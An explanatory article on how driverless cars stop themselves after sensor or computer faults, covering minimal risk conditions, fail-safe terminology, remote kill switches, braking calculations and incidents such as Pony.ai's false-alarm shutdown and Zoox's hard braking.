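# Emergency stops for driverless cars: does a fail-safe make a remote kill switch unnecessary?

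## What does it mean for a driverless car to fail safely?

A driverless car does all of its own driving, and nobody on board has to be ready to take over. The best-known kind is the robotaxi, which carries paying passengers in cities such as San Francisco and Phoenix. Driverless freight trucks are another kind. Because there is no driver to brake when something fails, manufacturers build these vehicles to stop themselves. A remote kill switch would also let someone outside the car stop it.

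One argument against a remote kill switch is that a driverless car cannot drive without its sensors and stops by itself when it loses them. On this view, nobody outside the car needs the power to stop it.

Aurora, an American developer of driverless trucks, made a similar argument to the US senator Edward Markey. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) wrote that a truck should stay safe even if the company's remote staff never answer its call for help, because it would then carry out a safe maneuver on its own, such as pulling off the freeway. Interiano made no claim about kill switches, but the reasoning is similar in that the vehicle's safety does not depend on a person far away.

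The doubtful premise, usually unstated, is that losing sensors is the only failure that matters. A car with every camera and radar working can still mistake a closed lane for an open one. Its self-checks may then find no fault, so the automatic stop never begins. Whether a fail-safe makes a remote kill switch unnecessary depends on how often that happens and whether anyone outside the car could notice and act in time.

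### What the driving system does

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. SAE, a standards body for vehicle engineers, uses "automated driving system" for the hardware and software that together can do the entire driving task on a sustained basis.

The driving task has five parts. The system senses its surroundings with cameras, radar and usually lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. It locates itself, often by matching sensor data against a stored map. It predicts where nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians will be over the next few seconds, plans a path and speed that keep clear of them, and then steers, brakes or accelerates. The cycle repeats many times a second. An error early in the cycle carries through to the end, and not every error is a sensor fault.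 For example, if the software labels a row of traffic cones as harmless debris, the planning stage can work perfectly and still produce a path through a work zone.

No system on the market drives everywhere. Each is designed for a particular set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions, called its operational design domain. SAE International's examples include a vehicle that runs only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles an hour, and a truck that hauls parts from a seaport to a warehouse 30 miles away along one prescribed route. It can be unclear whether a vehicle has left its domain, such as when rain starts or the lane markings fade for a hundred yards. SAE does not count every such change as leaving the domain, and it lets the system determine when conditions have become bad enough to give up driving.

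Who or what must handle a problem depends on the car's level of automation. At SAE Level 3, a person in the car must be ready to take over when the system signals. At Level 4, the system must handle the problem itself within the conditions it was designed for, and at Level 5 it must do so on any road an ordinary driver could manage. Robotaxis without a human driver are Level 4, and calling them that implies that they can stop themselves.

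### The minimal risk condition

The end of that process is called the minimal risk condition. SAE International defines it as a stable, stopped condition to which a person or the system may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip "cannot or should not be continued". The driving that gets the car there is the minimal risk maneuver. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary for automated vehicles, includes the maneuver in its definition and gives two examples. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder, slow gently to a stop and switch on its hazard lights. A slow urban shuttle with a damaged front lidar might stop where it is.

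The definitions require less than the word "minimal" suggests. In January 2020 BSI described a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised", but by June it had changed this to a condition reached "to reduce the risk", and later versions keep "reduce". The current British text also covers only trips that cannot continue, whereas SAE includes trips that should not, such as when a car is physically able to drive on but ought not to. With no driver on board, somebody or something else has to make that judgment. SAE names two occasions for it at Level 4, when the car has left its operational design domain and when a failure prevents the system from driving reliably. The system has to recognize either one before it can respond.

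Standards define the maneuver more precisely than what triggers it. ISO (2024), the international standard on minimal risk maneuvers, classifies them into types and sets control strategies and tests for the two simplest, a straight stop and a stop within the lane. It does not cover the detection methods that trigger them. Drafters of a United Nations regulation on automated driving also left open where the car should stop. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, their examples include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway, and driving to the nearest parking spot.

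Does a car stopped in a live traffic lane count as having reached minimal risk? Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, thinks the SAE definition blurs two ideas. The "attainable" condition is the best state the car can reach given all its limits, including those of its driving system. The "expected" condition is the state it should reach given the limits of the road and the rest of the vehicle, with no allowance for a weak driving system.

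Smith compares the stop a car can attain with the stop expected of it. If a driveshaft snaps in heavy traffic, the car may be physically unable to reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane is both the attainable and the expected result. The same is true when a blizzard makes a narrow road impassable for everybody. But if the car hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to check for a clear path to the shoulder, stopping in the lane may be the best it can do, even though the road is open and the car can still move. The expected result is still a stop on the shoulder, so Smith considers the driving system to have failed, even if nobody is to blame.

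Without a minimum of this kind, Smith argues, the definition is circular. If the minimal risk condition is whatever state a system can manage, then any system that reliably stops, anywhere, always achieves it, and the difference between Level 3 and Level 4 disappears. Smith concedes that the proposal requires someone to decide where the driving system ends and the rest of the vehicle begins, and that a brake actuator could fall on either side. In *ADS* (2026), a comment on the draft UN regulation, SAE pointed out a related gap. The draft did not require a report when a car stopped in an unsafe location, and it did not define "unsafe location".

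This weakens the second step of the argument, that a car without its sensors "stops by itself". Under the SAE definition, that can be true of a car that has stopped in the middle lane of a freeway.

### When the driving system itself is gone

A minimal risk maneuver needs a driving system that can still steer and brake. If the main power supply fails and a backup takes over, the system can still pull onto the shoulder. If the backup also fails, or the computers go down altogether, the system can't perform the maneuver. SAE International calls the response to this case a failure mitigation strategy, which is a function of the vehicle, outside the driving system, that brings the car to a controlled stop in its path. SAE says that Level 4 vehicles "may" have one, and treats the events that call for it as rare and catastrophic.

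"The car stops itself" can mean two different things. A working system can pick a place to stop and drive there, but if the computers fail, the car comes to rest on whatever stretch of road it was using at the time.

### Fail-safe, fail-degraded, fail-operational

Engineers use a second set of terms for how any system, from a steering motor to a whole car, behaves after a fault. These terms have been used inconsistently, and Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2022) tried to standardize them in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*. They classify a system first by whether it is still in a safe state, meaning one without unreasonable risk, then by whether it still does its job, and finally by how well it does it.

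For a combination of faults *f*, they write *o(f)* = 1 if the system is safe and still working, 0 if it is safe but has stopped working, and −1 if it is not safe. They then compare the performance still available, *p*ₐ*(f)*, with the normal level, *p*ₙₒₘ. The terms follow from these values:

| Term | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | *o(f)* = 1 and *p*ₐ*(f)* ≥ *p*ₙₒₘ | One of two steering motors goes limp and the other can supply all the force the car needs |
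| Fail-degraded | *o(f)* = 1 and *p*ₐ*(f)* < *p*ₙₒₘ | An engine in "limp-home" mode carries on at reduced speed |
| Fail-safe | *o(f)* = 0 | A separate emergency system brings the car to a stop after the main driving software fails |
| Fail-unsafe | *o(f)* = −1 | Any fault the design cannot handle safely |

Many engineers use "fail-operational" more loosely, for a system that keeps working at least long enough to finish a safe maneuver. That sense suits a driverless car better. Pulling onto a shoulder requires steering, brakes and some view of the road, so a car can be fail-safe as a whole only if several of its parts keep working after a fault.

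Stolte and colleagues caution that a label such as "fail-safe" applies to a system only with respect to particular faults. If the designers left even one combination of faults uncovered, the label is false for the system as a whole. Stolte and colleagues also assume that the designers specified the system adequately and allowed for all the limits of its technology. Their scheme therefore describes what happens when a part breaks, but it does not cover a car whose parts all work as designed and whose designers did not foresee a situation it meets on the road, so calling a car fail-safe in this sense does not resolve the doubt about the argument's premise.

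### Why a stopped car is not a stopped lift

The idea that stopping is safe comes from machines for which it is nearly true, such as lifts. When a lift detects a fault, its brakes hold it in the shaft. Nothing else uses that shaft, so no one else has to do anything to keep the stopped lift safe. The passengers can wait for a technician unless there is an emergency such as a fire.

Whether a stop is safe depends on the traffic behind as much as on the car. On a freeway at 65 miles an hour, the next vehicle covers about 95 feet every second, and its driver has to notice that the car ahead is standing still, then brake or change lanes. A halt from walking pace on a quiet side street is much closer to the case of the lift. Stolte and colleagues say that nobody can judge whether a state is safe without looking at the neighboring systems, which on a road include the other drivers. For the same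 reason, they hold that a minimal risk condition, the state the car's safety mechanisms bring it to, is not necessarily safe, since the remaining risk may still be too high. The number of cars that stop also matters. In Wuhan, China, a malfunction stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the middle of the road, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*.

### Three things called a kill switch

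The red emergency button on a factory machine typically cuts power to the moving parts. Doing the same to a driverless car could be dangerous. Cutting power to the driving computers disables the system that could steer the car to the shoulder, leaving only the car's failure mitigation strategy, if it has one. Cutting only the drive power, with the steering and brakes still working, would be less dangerous, but the car would still have to stop somewhere.

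A remote stop, which is what "remote kill switch" means in the argument above, is a command from outside that brings one car to a controlled halt. The driving system responds with a minimal risk maneuver, much as it would after detecting a fault of its own. A remote stop therefore depends on the driving software, which may have to choose where to stop just after misreading the road.

A fleet-wide stop halts or restricts many cars at once and may not involve braking. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the robotaxi company Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo also suspended commercial freeway rides in its other markets but continued freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel, according to Kelety (2026),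 in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. Such an order limits where the company may send its cars, so it can prevent the next dangerous trip but is poorly suited to stopping a car already heading toward a road crew.

Popular usage of "kill switch" is even looser. The Live in the Future headline *California Just Gave First Responders a 2-Minute Kill Switch for Robotaxis* applies the term to a Californian rule that requires cars to clear an emergency area within two minutes of an order, so a car obeying the order has to keep moving.

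### Remote assistance and remote driving

Many driverless fleets have people watching from a distance, but often none of them can take the controls. SAE International distinguishes remote assistance, in which a distant person gives the car information or advice while the car keeps driving itself, from remote driving, in which that person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. In one of its examples of assistance, a car stops for an object in its lane, and a remote worker sees through the cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the car it can proceed.

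Aurora's staff can only assist its trucks. They respond when a truck signals for help, and the truck acts on a suggestion only if its driving system finds a safe way to do so, Interiano explained. May Mobility, a robotaxi operator, similarly told Markey in its own letter that its assistants have no access to steering, brakes or speed, and that the car can reject, adjust or delay their suggestions.

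Philip Koopman, an engineer who specializes in the safety of automated vehicles, disputes that the line is so clear. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, he argues for the claim in the title and counts doing even part of the driving task remotely as driving. SAE's example of the empty bag lends this view some support, because it shows that the distinction is much less clear about who makes the judgment than about who moves the controls. The remote worker never touches the brake but does decide what the object is, and SAE's own list of driving tasks includes recognizing and classifying objects.

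A remote stop does not fit well under either remote assistance or remote driving. SAE defines remote assistance as help that lets a trip continue, whereas a stop command ends the trip. The sender also does not have to work the brakes in real time, as a remote driver would. The closest match in J3016 is a lever inside the car. SAE suggests that passengers in a vehicle without driver's controls might pull one to demand a stop, and the system would then either reach a minimal risk condition, for instance on an adjacent shoulder, or stop in its path. With a remote stop, someone would demand the same response over a wireless link, and that person may know the car's surroundings only through its cameras.

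## How does the car stop itself when a sensor or computer fails?

When part of a driverless car breaks, the car's own checks have to detect the problem. The automated driving system then determines what it can still do, chooses a maneuver, stops the car and keeps it stopped. From freeway speed, this takes roughly 8 to 15 seconds, nearly all of it spent braking.

Engineers distinguish a fault from a failure. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a part to fail, and a failure as the end of the part's intended behavior. Ackermann (2023) adopts both definitions in *Safe Halt as Fail-safe Concept for Automated Driving Systems*, a study of emergency stops. For example, a cracked solder joint in a radar is a fault, and if the crack opens and the radar stops working, the radar has failed.

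### Detecting the fault

The car tests its own hardware for damage. When the car starts up, and at intervals while it drives, a computer runs a calculation with a known answer and checks its memory for errors. A lidar can check that its spinning parts turn at the right speed and that its laser has the right power. These tests miss some ordinary problems. For example, a camera with mud on its lens can pass every electrical test.

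Heartbeat signals reveal when a part has stopped working altogether. Each computer sends a short message at fixed intervals, and a separate monitor checks that each message arrives on time. If the interval is 10 milliseconds and the monitor allows three misses, it detects a dead computer within about 40 milliseconds, during which a car at 30 m/s (67 miles an hour) travels a little over a meter. A frozen computer can keep sending the same old message, so the message usually includes a counter that goes up by one each time, which lets the monitor detect repeats.

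A plausibility check compares a reading with what is physically possible. No car can go from 30 m/s to a standstill in a hundredth of a second, so a wheel sensor that reports this must be wrong. Matute-Peaspan, Perez and Zubizarreta (2020), in *A Fail-Operational Control Architecture Approach and Dead-Reckoning Strategy*, built a related monitor for satellite positioning, which continuously grades the quality of the signal. If the grade falls too low, or the receiver loses power, the monitor switches to a position calculated from other sensors and flags the positioning failure to the planning software.

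A car can detect a fault by comparing two sensors that measure the same thing. With a third, it can also identify the faulty sensor by going with the majority. Waymo's cars have two inertial units, which track the car's motion from its accelerations and turns. The units cross-check each other, and either can take over if the other has a fault. Waymo does not explain how the car identifies the faulty unit, but it could use a self-test or compare the units with the wheel speeds.

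Engineers also have to decide how much disagreement counts as a fault, since healthy sensors never agree exactly. Researchers at Keio University in Japan modeled a typical set of sensors in *Minimum Risk Maneuver Strategy for Automated Driving System Under Multiple Conditions* (2026). In their model, lidar measures distance to within 5 centimeters, but long-range radar only to within 1 to 3 meters. Ordinary noise will stop healthy cars on freeways if the threshold is too tight, but real faults will go unnoticed for longer if it is too loose.

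ISO's maneuver standard, ISO 23793-1, does not specify what triggers a maneuver, because so many events can start one and companies classify them differently. None of these checks reliably catches software that misreads good data from a working sensor.

### The time between fault and hazard

ISO 26262 gives engineers a time budget for each dangerous fault. The fault-tolerant time interval is the shortest time in which the fault could lead to a hazardous event if no safety mechanism stepped in. Detection and reaction together have to fit inside it:

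detection time + reaction time < fault-tolerant time interval

The reaction can either stop the car within the interval or put it into what the standard calls emergency operation, in which backups keep the risk acceptable until the car reaches a safe state. Designers have to specify how long the car can stay in that mode.

How long the backup has to act depends on the fault and the situation. Suppose a steering fault accelerates a car sideways at 1 m/s². A car 2 meters wide in the middle of a 3.6-meter lane has 0.8 meters to spare on each side, so it reaches the line after √(2 × 0.8 ÷ 1), or about 1.3 seconds. The backup has to act sooner than that, because it must stop the sideways movement before the car reaches the line. Losing the forward view on an empty road usually leaves more time, because there is nothing close ahead to hit.

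Even with hard braking, a car takes about five seconds to stop from 30 m/s, so the brakes alone cannot deal with a steering fault. A second steering motor has to take over within a fraction of a second, and the car then stops in emergency operation. To stop itself safely, a car therefore needs backup parts that are already running when the fault occurs.

### The backups

Waymo's cars have a second steering motor with its own controllers and power supply. A complete second braking system can stop the car if the first one fails. Each critical driving system has an independent power source. Separate collision-avoidance systems monitor the road ahead and behind for vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Waymo designed them to slow or stop the car if the main system does not respond.

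In Waymo's earlier design, a backup computer took over if the main one failed and brought the car to a stop, according to the *Waymo Safety Report* (2020). Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) compares the newest design to "two independent engines" that normally run together, with either one taking over if the other has a fault. The module also contains two custom chips, either of which can replace the other, as SiliconANGLE reports in *Waymo details the custom chip in its autonomous driving system* (2026).

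Waymo does not say how much of the driving one half of the computer can do alone, or whether the car would finish its trip. The computer is fail-operational in the strict sense of Stolte and colleagues if one half can do everything, and fail-degraded if that half can drive only more slowly or on easier roads. SiliconANGLE reports that most of Waymo's roughly 4,000 vehicles are Jaguars, an older model, so most of the fleet may not have the new design yet.

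Overlapping sensors are a weaker kind of backup because one type can't do everything another can. Waymo's latest system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. According to Waymo (2026), lidar and radar maintain the car's picture of its surroundings when something limits a camera's view, and short-range lidars cover some of the same areas as the cameras. But neither lidar nor radar can detect the color of a traffic light, so a car that loses its forward cameras might still measure the position of every vehicle at an intersection without being able to tell whether the light is red.

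A backup also helps little if the same event disables both it and the main part. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), an industry paper, gives the example of an insect swarm that blinds several sensors at once. Two computers on the same power supply could also fail together, so Waymo separates their supplies.

Ackermann evaluated a design from UNICARagil, a German research project on automated vehicles, for handling the loss of the main planning software or the main sensors. While the planning software works, it continually prepares an emergency path to a stopping place. If the software or the main sensors fail, a separate unit follows that path. The unit has its own sensors, including radar and ultrasound, and changes the car's speed if it detects something in the way.

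With this design, the car doesn't have to work out a route from scratch just after the failure. Ackermann found that the design made the car fail-safe for a large share of the possible combinations of faults and recommended further validation in public traffic. However, the path is based on the road as it was before the failure. If another car has since blocked the shoulder, the separate unit can slow down for it but then has to stop short of the intended place.

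### What the car can still do

The car next has to choose a way of stopping that it can still carry out. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium distinguishes between "park vehicle", in which the car leaves the traffic lane, and "stop-in-path", in which it stays in the lane. Parking requires steering, brakes, drive power and the ability to detect other road users. The car cannot park if an axle is broken, or if a steering or braking motor still fails to respond to commands after the backup systems engage. The consortium also recommends a stop in path when several redundant sensors contradict one another, because the car can no longer determine which data is correct.

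In mild cases, a car with enough redundancy may complete its trip, perhaps at a lower speed or only on certain roads. Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems*, argue that a driving system needs a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions because it can lose its abilities in many ways.

The Keio team worked out how losing each sensor would affect a highway stop. Their model car has one lidar, eight radars and four cameras. They asked which of these supply the information needed for a stop: the lane markings, the state of the shoulder, and the position and speed of nearby vehicles. They then used a standard method called a hazard and operability study to examine what happens if all or part of an input disappears.

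In their model, losing the forward cameras restricts the car more than losing the lidar. Only those cameras can detect lane markings, so the team advises against changing lanes or steering to stay in the lane if they fail. Losing the right camera rules out a stop on the right shoulder, because the car can no longer confirm that the shoulder is usable. If the lidar fails but the radars still work, the car can still detect nearby vehicles, but it measures their distance and speed less accurately. The car loses sight of an area only when the lidar and the radar covering it both fail.

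A good map could make the loss of the forward cameras less serious. When no lane marking is visible, ISO allows a car to find the edge of its lane from other features, such as crash barriers or its position on a digital map. But the map would not show a temporary change, such as a lane that a road crew has moved for the night.

### Choosing a maneuver

The three types of maneuver in ISO 23793-1 differ mainly in how much steering they involve:

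| Type | What the car does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Straight stop | Slows down without steering | Brakes and some view ahead |
| 2. In-lane stop | Slows down and steers to stay in its lane | The above, plus steering and a way to locate the lane |
| 3. Road-shoulder stop | Leaves the traffic lanes and stops on the shoulder | The above, plus a view of neighboring lanes and the shoulder, and usually drive power |

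BSI's *ISO/TC 204 N 4732, ISO/NP 23793-1 Intelligent transport systems*, an earlier proposal, listed five types of stop, with separate types for stopping in an adjacent lane, on a shoulder and in a parking lane. In August 2024, less than a month after publishing the standard, ISO registered a project to write the missing requirements and tests for the road-shoulder stop.

A car generally tries to stop on the shoulder first. If it cannot get there, it stops in its lane, and if it cannot follow the lane, it brakes in a straight line. Once it starts a maneuver, it generally avoids switching to a more complicated one, according to the Keio team's summary of the standard. *Automated vehicles* (2026), an analysis of what should happen after such stops, notes that the shoulder usually carries the least risk, especially on a highway. But reaching the shoulder can take several lane changes, and each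 one depends on sensors that may be damaged.

ISO describes the aim as the safest achievable stop rather than the quickest, so the maneuver is not an emergency brake. The car's normal collision avoidance keeps running during the maneuver and can brake harder if something appears in front. The car may break a traffic rule, for instance by stopping in a lane, if that reduces the risk. Once the maneuver begins, the driving system cannot return to normal driving by itself, even if the fault clears. Waymo tells its passengers that the car will pull over or, if necessary, stop in the road when it determines that this is safest.

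### Stopping from 30 meters a second

Braking distance follows from two facts. A car that slows from speed *v* at a constant rate *a* takes *v*/*a* seconds to stop, and its average speed on the way is *v*/2. Multiplying the two gives *v*²/2*a*. The car also covers *v* × *t* meters during the reaction time *t*, before the brakes take effect, so the total distance is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

At 30 m/s, with half a second for detection and reaction, the results are:

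| Deceleration | Braking time | Braking distance | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² (gentle) | 15 s | 225 m | 240 m |
| 4 m/s² (firm) | 7.5 s | 112.5 m | 127.5 m |
| 6 m/s² (hard) | 5 s | 75 m | 90 m |

Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car travelling at 15 m/s needs only a quarter of the distance it needs at 30 m/s. Robotaxi companies do plan for high speeds. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), filed with California's utilities regulator before the freeway ban, included freeways and all speed limits in the company's operational design domain. Waymo added that its driving system is designed to be able to reach a minimal risk condition if the car meets conditions outside its operating limits.

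During a firm stop, the car must keep checking more than 100 meters of road ahead. A gentle stop takes it beyond the 200-meter forward range of the sensors in the Keio model, onto road that was out of view when the fault occurred. A car that has lost its forward sensors can briefly rely on the last picture they provided, but this soon goes out of date because another driver could cut in from the next lane within two or three seconds.

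The car also has to follow the lane as it stops. On a gentle bend with a radius of 1,000 meters, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² with its wheels pointing straight ahead ends up about 6 meters to the side of its original path, well into the next lane or off the road. If it brakes at 2 m/s², it ends up about 25 meters to the side. Braking in a straight line is therefore a reasonable choice only on a straight road.

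How hard the car brakes also affects the traffic behind it. Suppose another car follows 60 meters back at the same speed, and its driver does not notice the car ahead slowing. If the driverless car brakes at 4 m/s², the other car hits it after 5.5 seconds. At 2 m/s², it does so after 7.7 seconds. Sudden braking can be worse than the problem it responds to. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) argues this about remotely driven cars that brake as soon as they lose their connection, and its simulation found a non-negligible probability of a rear-end collision.

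A longer maneuver gives other drivers more time but depends on the damaged car for longer. The backup power has to last for the whole maneuver. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium describes a car in stop-and-go traffic that runs out of backup power before it can reach the side of the road. The consortium recommends that a car always keep enough power for a controlled stop from its top speed.

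Once the car has stopped, something has to hold it still, which ISO calls standstill management. The consortium wants the method to work without electrical power, since the power may have failed. An electric parking brake can do this if its mechanism stays clamped after the motor has tightened it. If the car has stopped in a traffic lane because part of it failed, *Automated vehicles* recommends checking whether it can still reach the shoulder.

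### Simulated stops with failed sensors

Matute-Peaspan and colleagues tested an early version of this sequence in 2020, with a simulated 16-ton electric bus on a route through the port of Málaga in Spain. The satellite signal got worse and then failed. The bus could not stop just anywhere, because its map marked some stretches as unsuitable for stopping.

The bus continued by dead reckoning, estimating its position from its last known location and its speed and direction since then. It slowed to 1.5 m/s, about walking pace, and looked for a free stretch of shoulder. In one run it pulled in before reaching a parked vehicle, and in another it passed the vehicle first. In a third run, two parked vehicles left too little room, so the bus continued toward the next shoulder.

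The method worked in all three runs, but the error in the estimated position grew as the bus traveled. A heading error of one degree puts a vehicle 1.7 meters off course after 100 meters, almost half the width of the 4-meter lane in the simulation. The researchers therefore recommended dead reckoning only for short times or distances. Their test assumed that the bus could still detect every object within 60 meters, so it covered only the loss of positioning.

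The 2026 study by the Keio team considered a car that also loses its sight at highway speed. The team's strategy places an imaginary vehicle or obstacle in every area that the car can no longer observe. It places a stationary obstacle in front, at the last recorded position of the vehicle ahead, or 200 meters away if the road was clear. It also places a vehicle behind, approaching at the speed limit, and another to the side, keeping pace with the car.

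The car then treats real and imaginary objects in much the same way. For each one it calculates the time to collision, which is the distance divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, and classes anything under 5 seconds as dangerous. It also tries to stay at least 2 seconds behind anything in front. Depending on the results, it holds its speed or brakes at between 2 and 6 m/s². Under this rule, a car that lost its forward view at 30 m/s on a clear road would brake at about 2.5 m/s² and stop after 180 meters, leaving a 10 percent margin before the imaginary obstacle.

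The team tested the strategy in three scenarios in the driving simulator CARLA. They chose the sensor failures in advance and told the software about them, so the tests do not show whether a car would have detected the faults. Every failed sensor was also completely dead. The team left sensors that give slightly wrong readings, which would be harder to deal with, for later work.

In one scenario, the car lost its lidar and left-side radars at 25 m/s in the middle lane of a three-lane highway. A slower vehicle was 50 meters ahead, and a faster one was coming up in the right lane. The car braked at 4 m/s² for about two seconds, then waited for a gap. It moved into the right lane after 7.5 seconds, began moving onto the shoulder after 12 seconds, and stopped there. The blind area on its left did not matter because the car was moving away from it. The team noted that the strategy was cautious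 about moving right, and a car in heavier traffic might never find an acceptable gap.

Another scenario compared the strategy with constant braking. The car was traveling at 22 m/s when it lost its lidar and rear radars, and a vehicle it could no longer detect was approaching at 30 m/s from 50 meters behind. When the car braked at a constant 4 m/s², the vehicle behind hit it after 2.75 seconds. The adaptive strategy avoided the collision by holding the car's speed for the first 2.6 seconds and slowing only when the vehicle in front did. After 5 seconds, the car braked to a stop.

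This is the study's best evidence that a smarter maneuver can prevent a crash, but it is a single comparison. The stated speeds and distances suggest a collision at about 3.5 seconds, not 2.75, so the exact time seems to depend on details of the simulation. The result also depends on the assumption that the driver behind begins to brake two seconds after the car displays a warning on its exterior. A real driver might not see the warning or know what it means.

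The remaining scenario had the narrowest margin. The car lost its lidar and front radars at 25 m/s, with one vehicle 100 meters ahead and a slightly faster one 50 meters behind. The strategy placed an imaginary stationary obstacle where the vehicle ahead was last detected. The car began to brake for it but held its speed three times to give the driver behind more room, using up road in front each time. It stopped 1.3 meters short of the obstacle. The team warned that if the vehicle behind had been closer or faster, or its driver slower to react, braking for an obstacle that might not exist could have caused a rear-end collision.

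## When does an automatic stop cause harm?

In the Keio team's simulations, the car had good reason to stop because it had lost some of its sensors. On public roads, driverless cars have also shut down over faults that did not exist, started moving again with a person trapped underneath, and stopped in the path of fast traffic.

### A false alarm in Fremont

On October 28, 2021, a test car run by Pony.ai, a robotaxi developer, turned right in Fremont, California, and hit a small street sign on the median. Nobody was hurt. The automated driving system had shut down less than two and a half seconds before the collision. The car had no human safety operator, according to IoT World Today's *Pony.ai Recalls Three Vehicles With Autonomous Driving software*.

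In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022) to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, Pony.ai blamed one of the car's self-checks, which looks for mismatches in location data. The check treated a tiny rounding discrepancy as a real mismatch.

Computers store most decimal fractions only approximately. In ordinary computer arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004. Two calculations of the same position can therefore differ slightly in their last digits, and a check that requires an exact match would treat them as different positions. Pony.ai did not say how large a difference its check allowed, but said that the error occurred only in a very rare combination of circumstances.

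The false alarm need not have caused a crash. The car could still locate itself, so it could probably have slowed down and pulled over, as the simulated bus in Málaga did even after actually losing its satellite signal. Instead, the check shut down the whole driving system, and the car's momentum carried it into the sign. Pony.ai did not give the speed, but at 25 miles an hour a car that does not brake covers about 28 meters in two and a half seconds.

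A remote stop could not have helped, because the car was already shutting down. Pony.ai fixed the code that evening and updated all three affected vehicles the next day. California suspended the company's driverless testing permit in December, and NHTSA later called the case the first recall of an automated driving system, according to a Reuters report in the AI Incident Database.

### Injuries from hard braking

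A sudden stop can injure the people inside even if the car hits nothing. Sudden braking and swerving caused at least 24 injuries in test vehicles of Waymo and Amazon's Zoox in 2024 and 2025, according to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*. The figure comes from test drivers' injury records that TechCrunch obtained from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration.

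Transdev, a contractor that employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 of the injuries in 2025, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. Aggressive braking caused most of them. One driver in Phoenix was off work for more than 150 days after a car braked without explanation. The braking had no clear reason in at least two other cases.

Some of the stops may have been correct. One Waymo car braked so hard for children in its path that the test driver took 175 days off work. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* points out that the injury totals rose as the companies drove more test miles, so the totals are a poor measure of how often such injuries happen. Zoox told TechCrunch that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were minimal compared with the millions of miles driven.

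The shutdowns at Zoox are closer to the Pony.ai case. According to BGR, a "nogo" event occurs when an internal problem completely shuts down the autonomous systems and the vehicle stops suddenly. A minimal risk maneuver is supposed to avoid extremely abrupt braking, but a Zoox employee told TechCrunch that these shutdowns can cause it, even at high speed.

Zoox's cars have also braked hard because they misjudged other road users. Zoox (2025) described two cases to NHTSA, both from April 2024. In Las Vegas, a test car braked "unnecessarily hard" for a cyclist in the next lane, and a motorcycle speeding up to overtake hit the car from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcycle travelling between lanes came up quickly behind another test car. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked, and the motorcycle hit the car.

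NHTSA found in *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) that hard braking had contributed to four collisions, three of them with injuries. Zoox argued that the problem was too rare and too minor to count as a defect, but it recalled the software. NHTSA closed the case after seeing data showing that the update had worked. But in July 2026, Zoox test drivers told TechCrunch that their cars still braked too hard.

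### Fewer false stops or fewer missed faults

A looser threshold causes fewer false alarms but slows detection. Suppose a car compares the readings of two distance sensors ten times a second. The standard deviation measures how much the readings typically differ because of random noise. If the noise follows a bell curve and each comparison is independent, an alarm set at three standard deviations goes off about 97 times an hour in a healthy car. At five standard deviations, it goes off about once in 48 hours.

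If a real fault shifts one sensor by two standard deviations, the more sensitive alarm takes 0.6 seconds on average to detect it, while the less sensitive one takes 74 seconds. At 30 m/s, the car travels more than two kilometers in 74 seconds.

One common way to reduce false alarms is to wait until several comparisons in a row exceed the limit. If the more sensitive alarm requires three in a row, a healthy car has a false alarm only about once in 1,400 hours. A large fault takes a fifth of a second longer to detect, but the small fault now takes about 30 seconds. Real sensors would do worse, because rain or spray can disturb many readings in a row.

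The best setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The following table illustrates this with invented rates for a fleet that drives a million hours and has 100 dangerous faults in that time. We assume that one in 1,000 false stops and one in 10 missed faults injure someone.

| Sensitivity | False stops | Missed faults | Injuries from false stops | Injuries from missed faults | Total injuries |
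|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2,000 | 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Medium | 200 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Low | 20 | 20 | 0.02 | 2 | 2.02 |

Injuries are lowest here at medium sensitivity, although about two thirds of the stops at that setting are false alarms. Real faults are so rare that even a low rate of false alarms causes more stops than the faults do.

If false stops were ten times as dangerous, as they might be on a freeway, the totals would be 20.1 for high sensitivity, 2.5 for medium and 2.2 for low, making low slightly better than medium. But missed faults are also more dangerous at high speed, and if both risks grew tenfold, medium would be best again. A setting that suits city streets may therefore be wrong for freeways, and engineers need to know both risks to choose a setting.

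If a doubtful alarm only makes the car slow down and look for a place to pull over, a false alarm does less harm, so engineers can use a more sensitive check. Pony.ai's check was especially risky because it shut everything down over a minor discrepancy.

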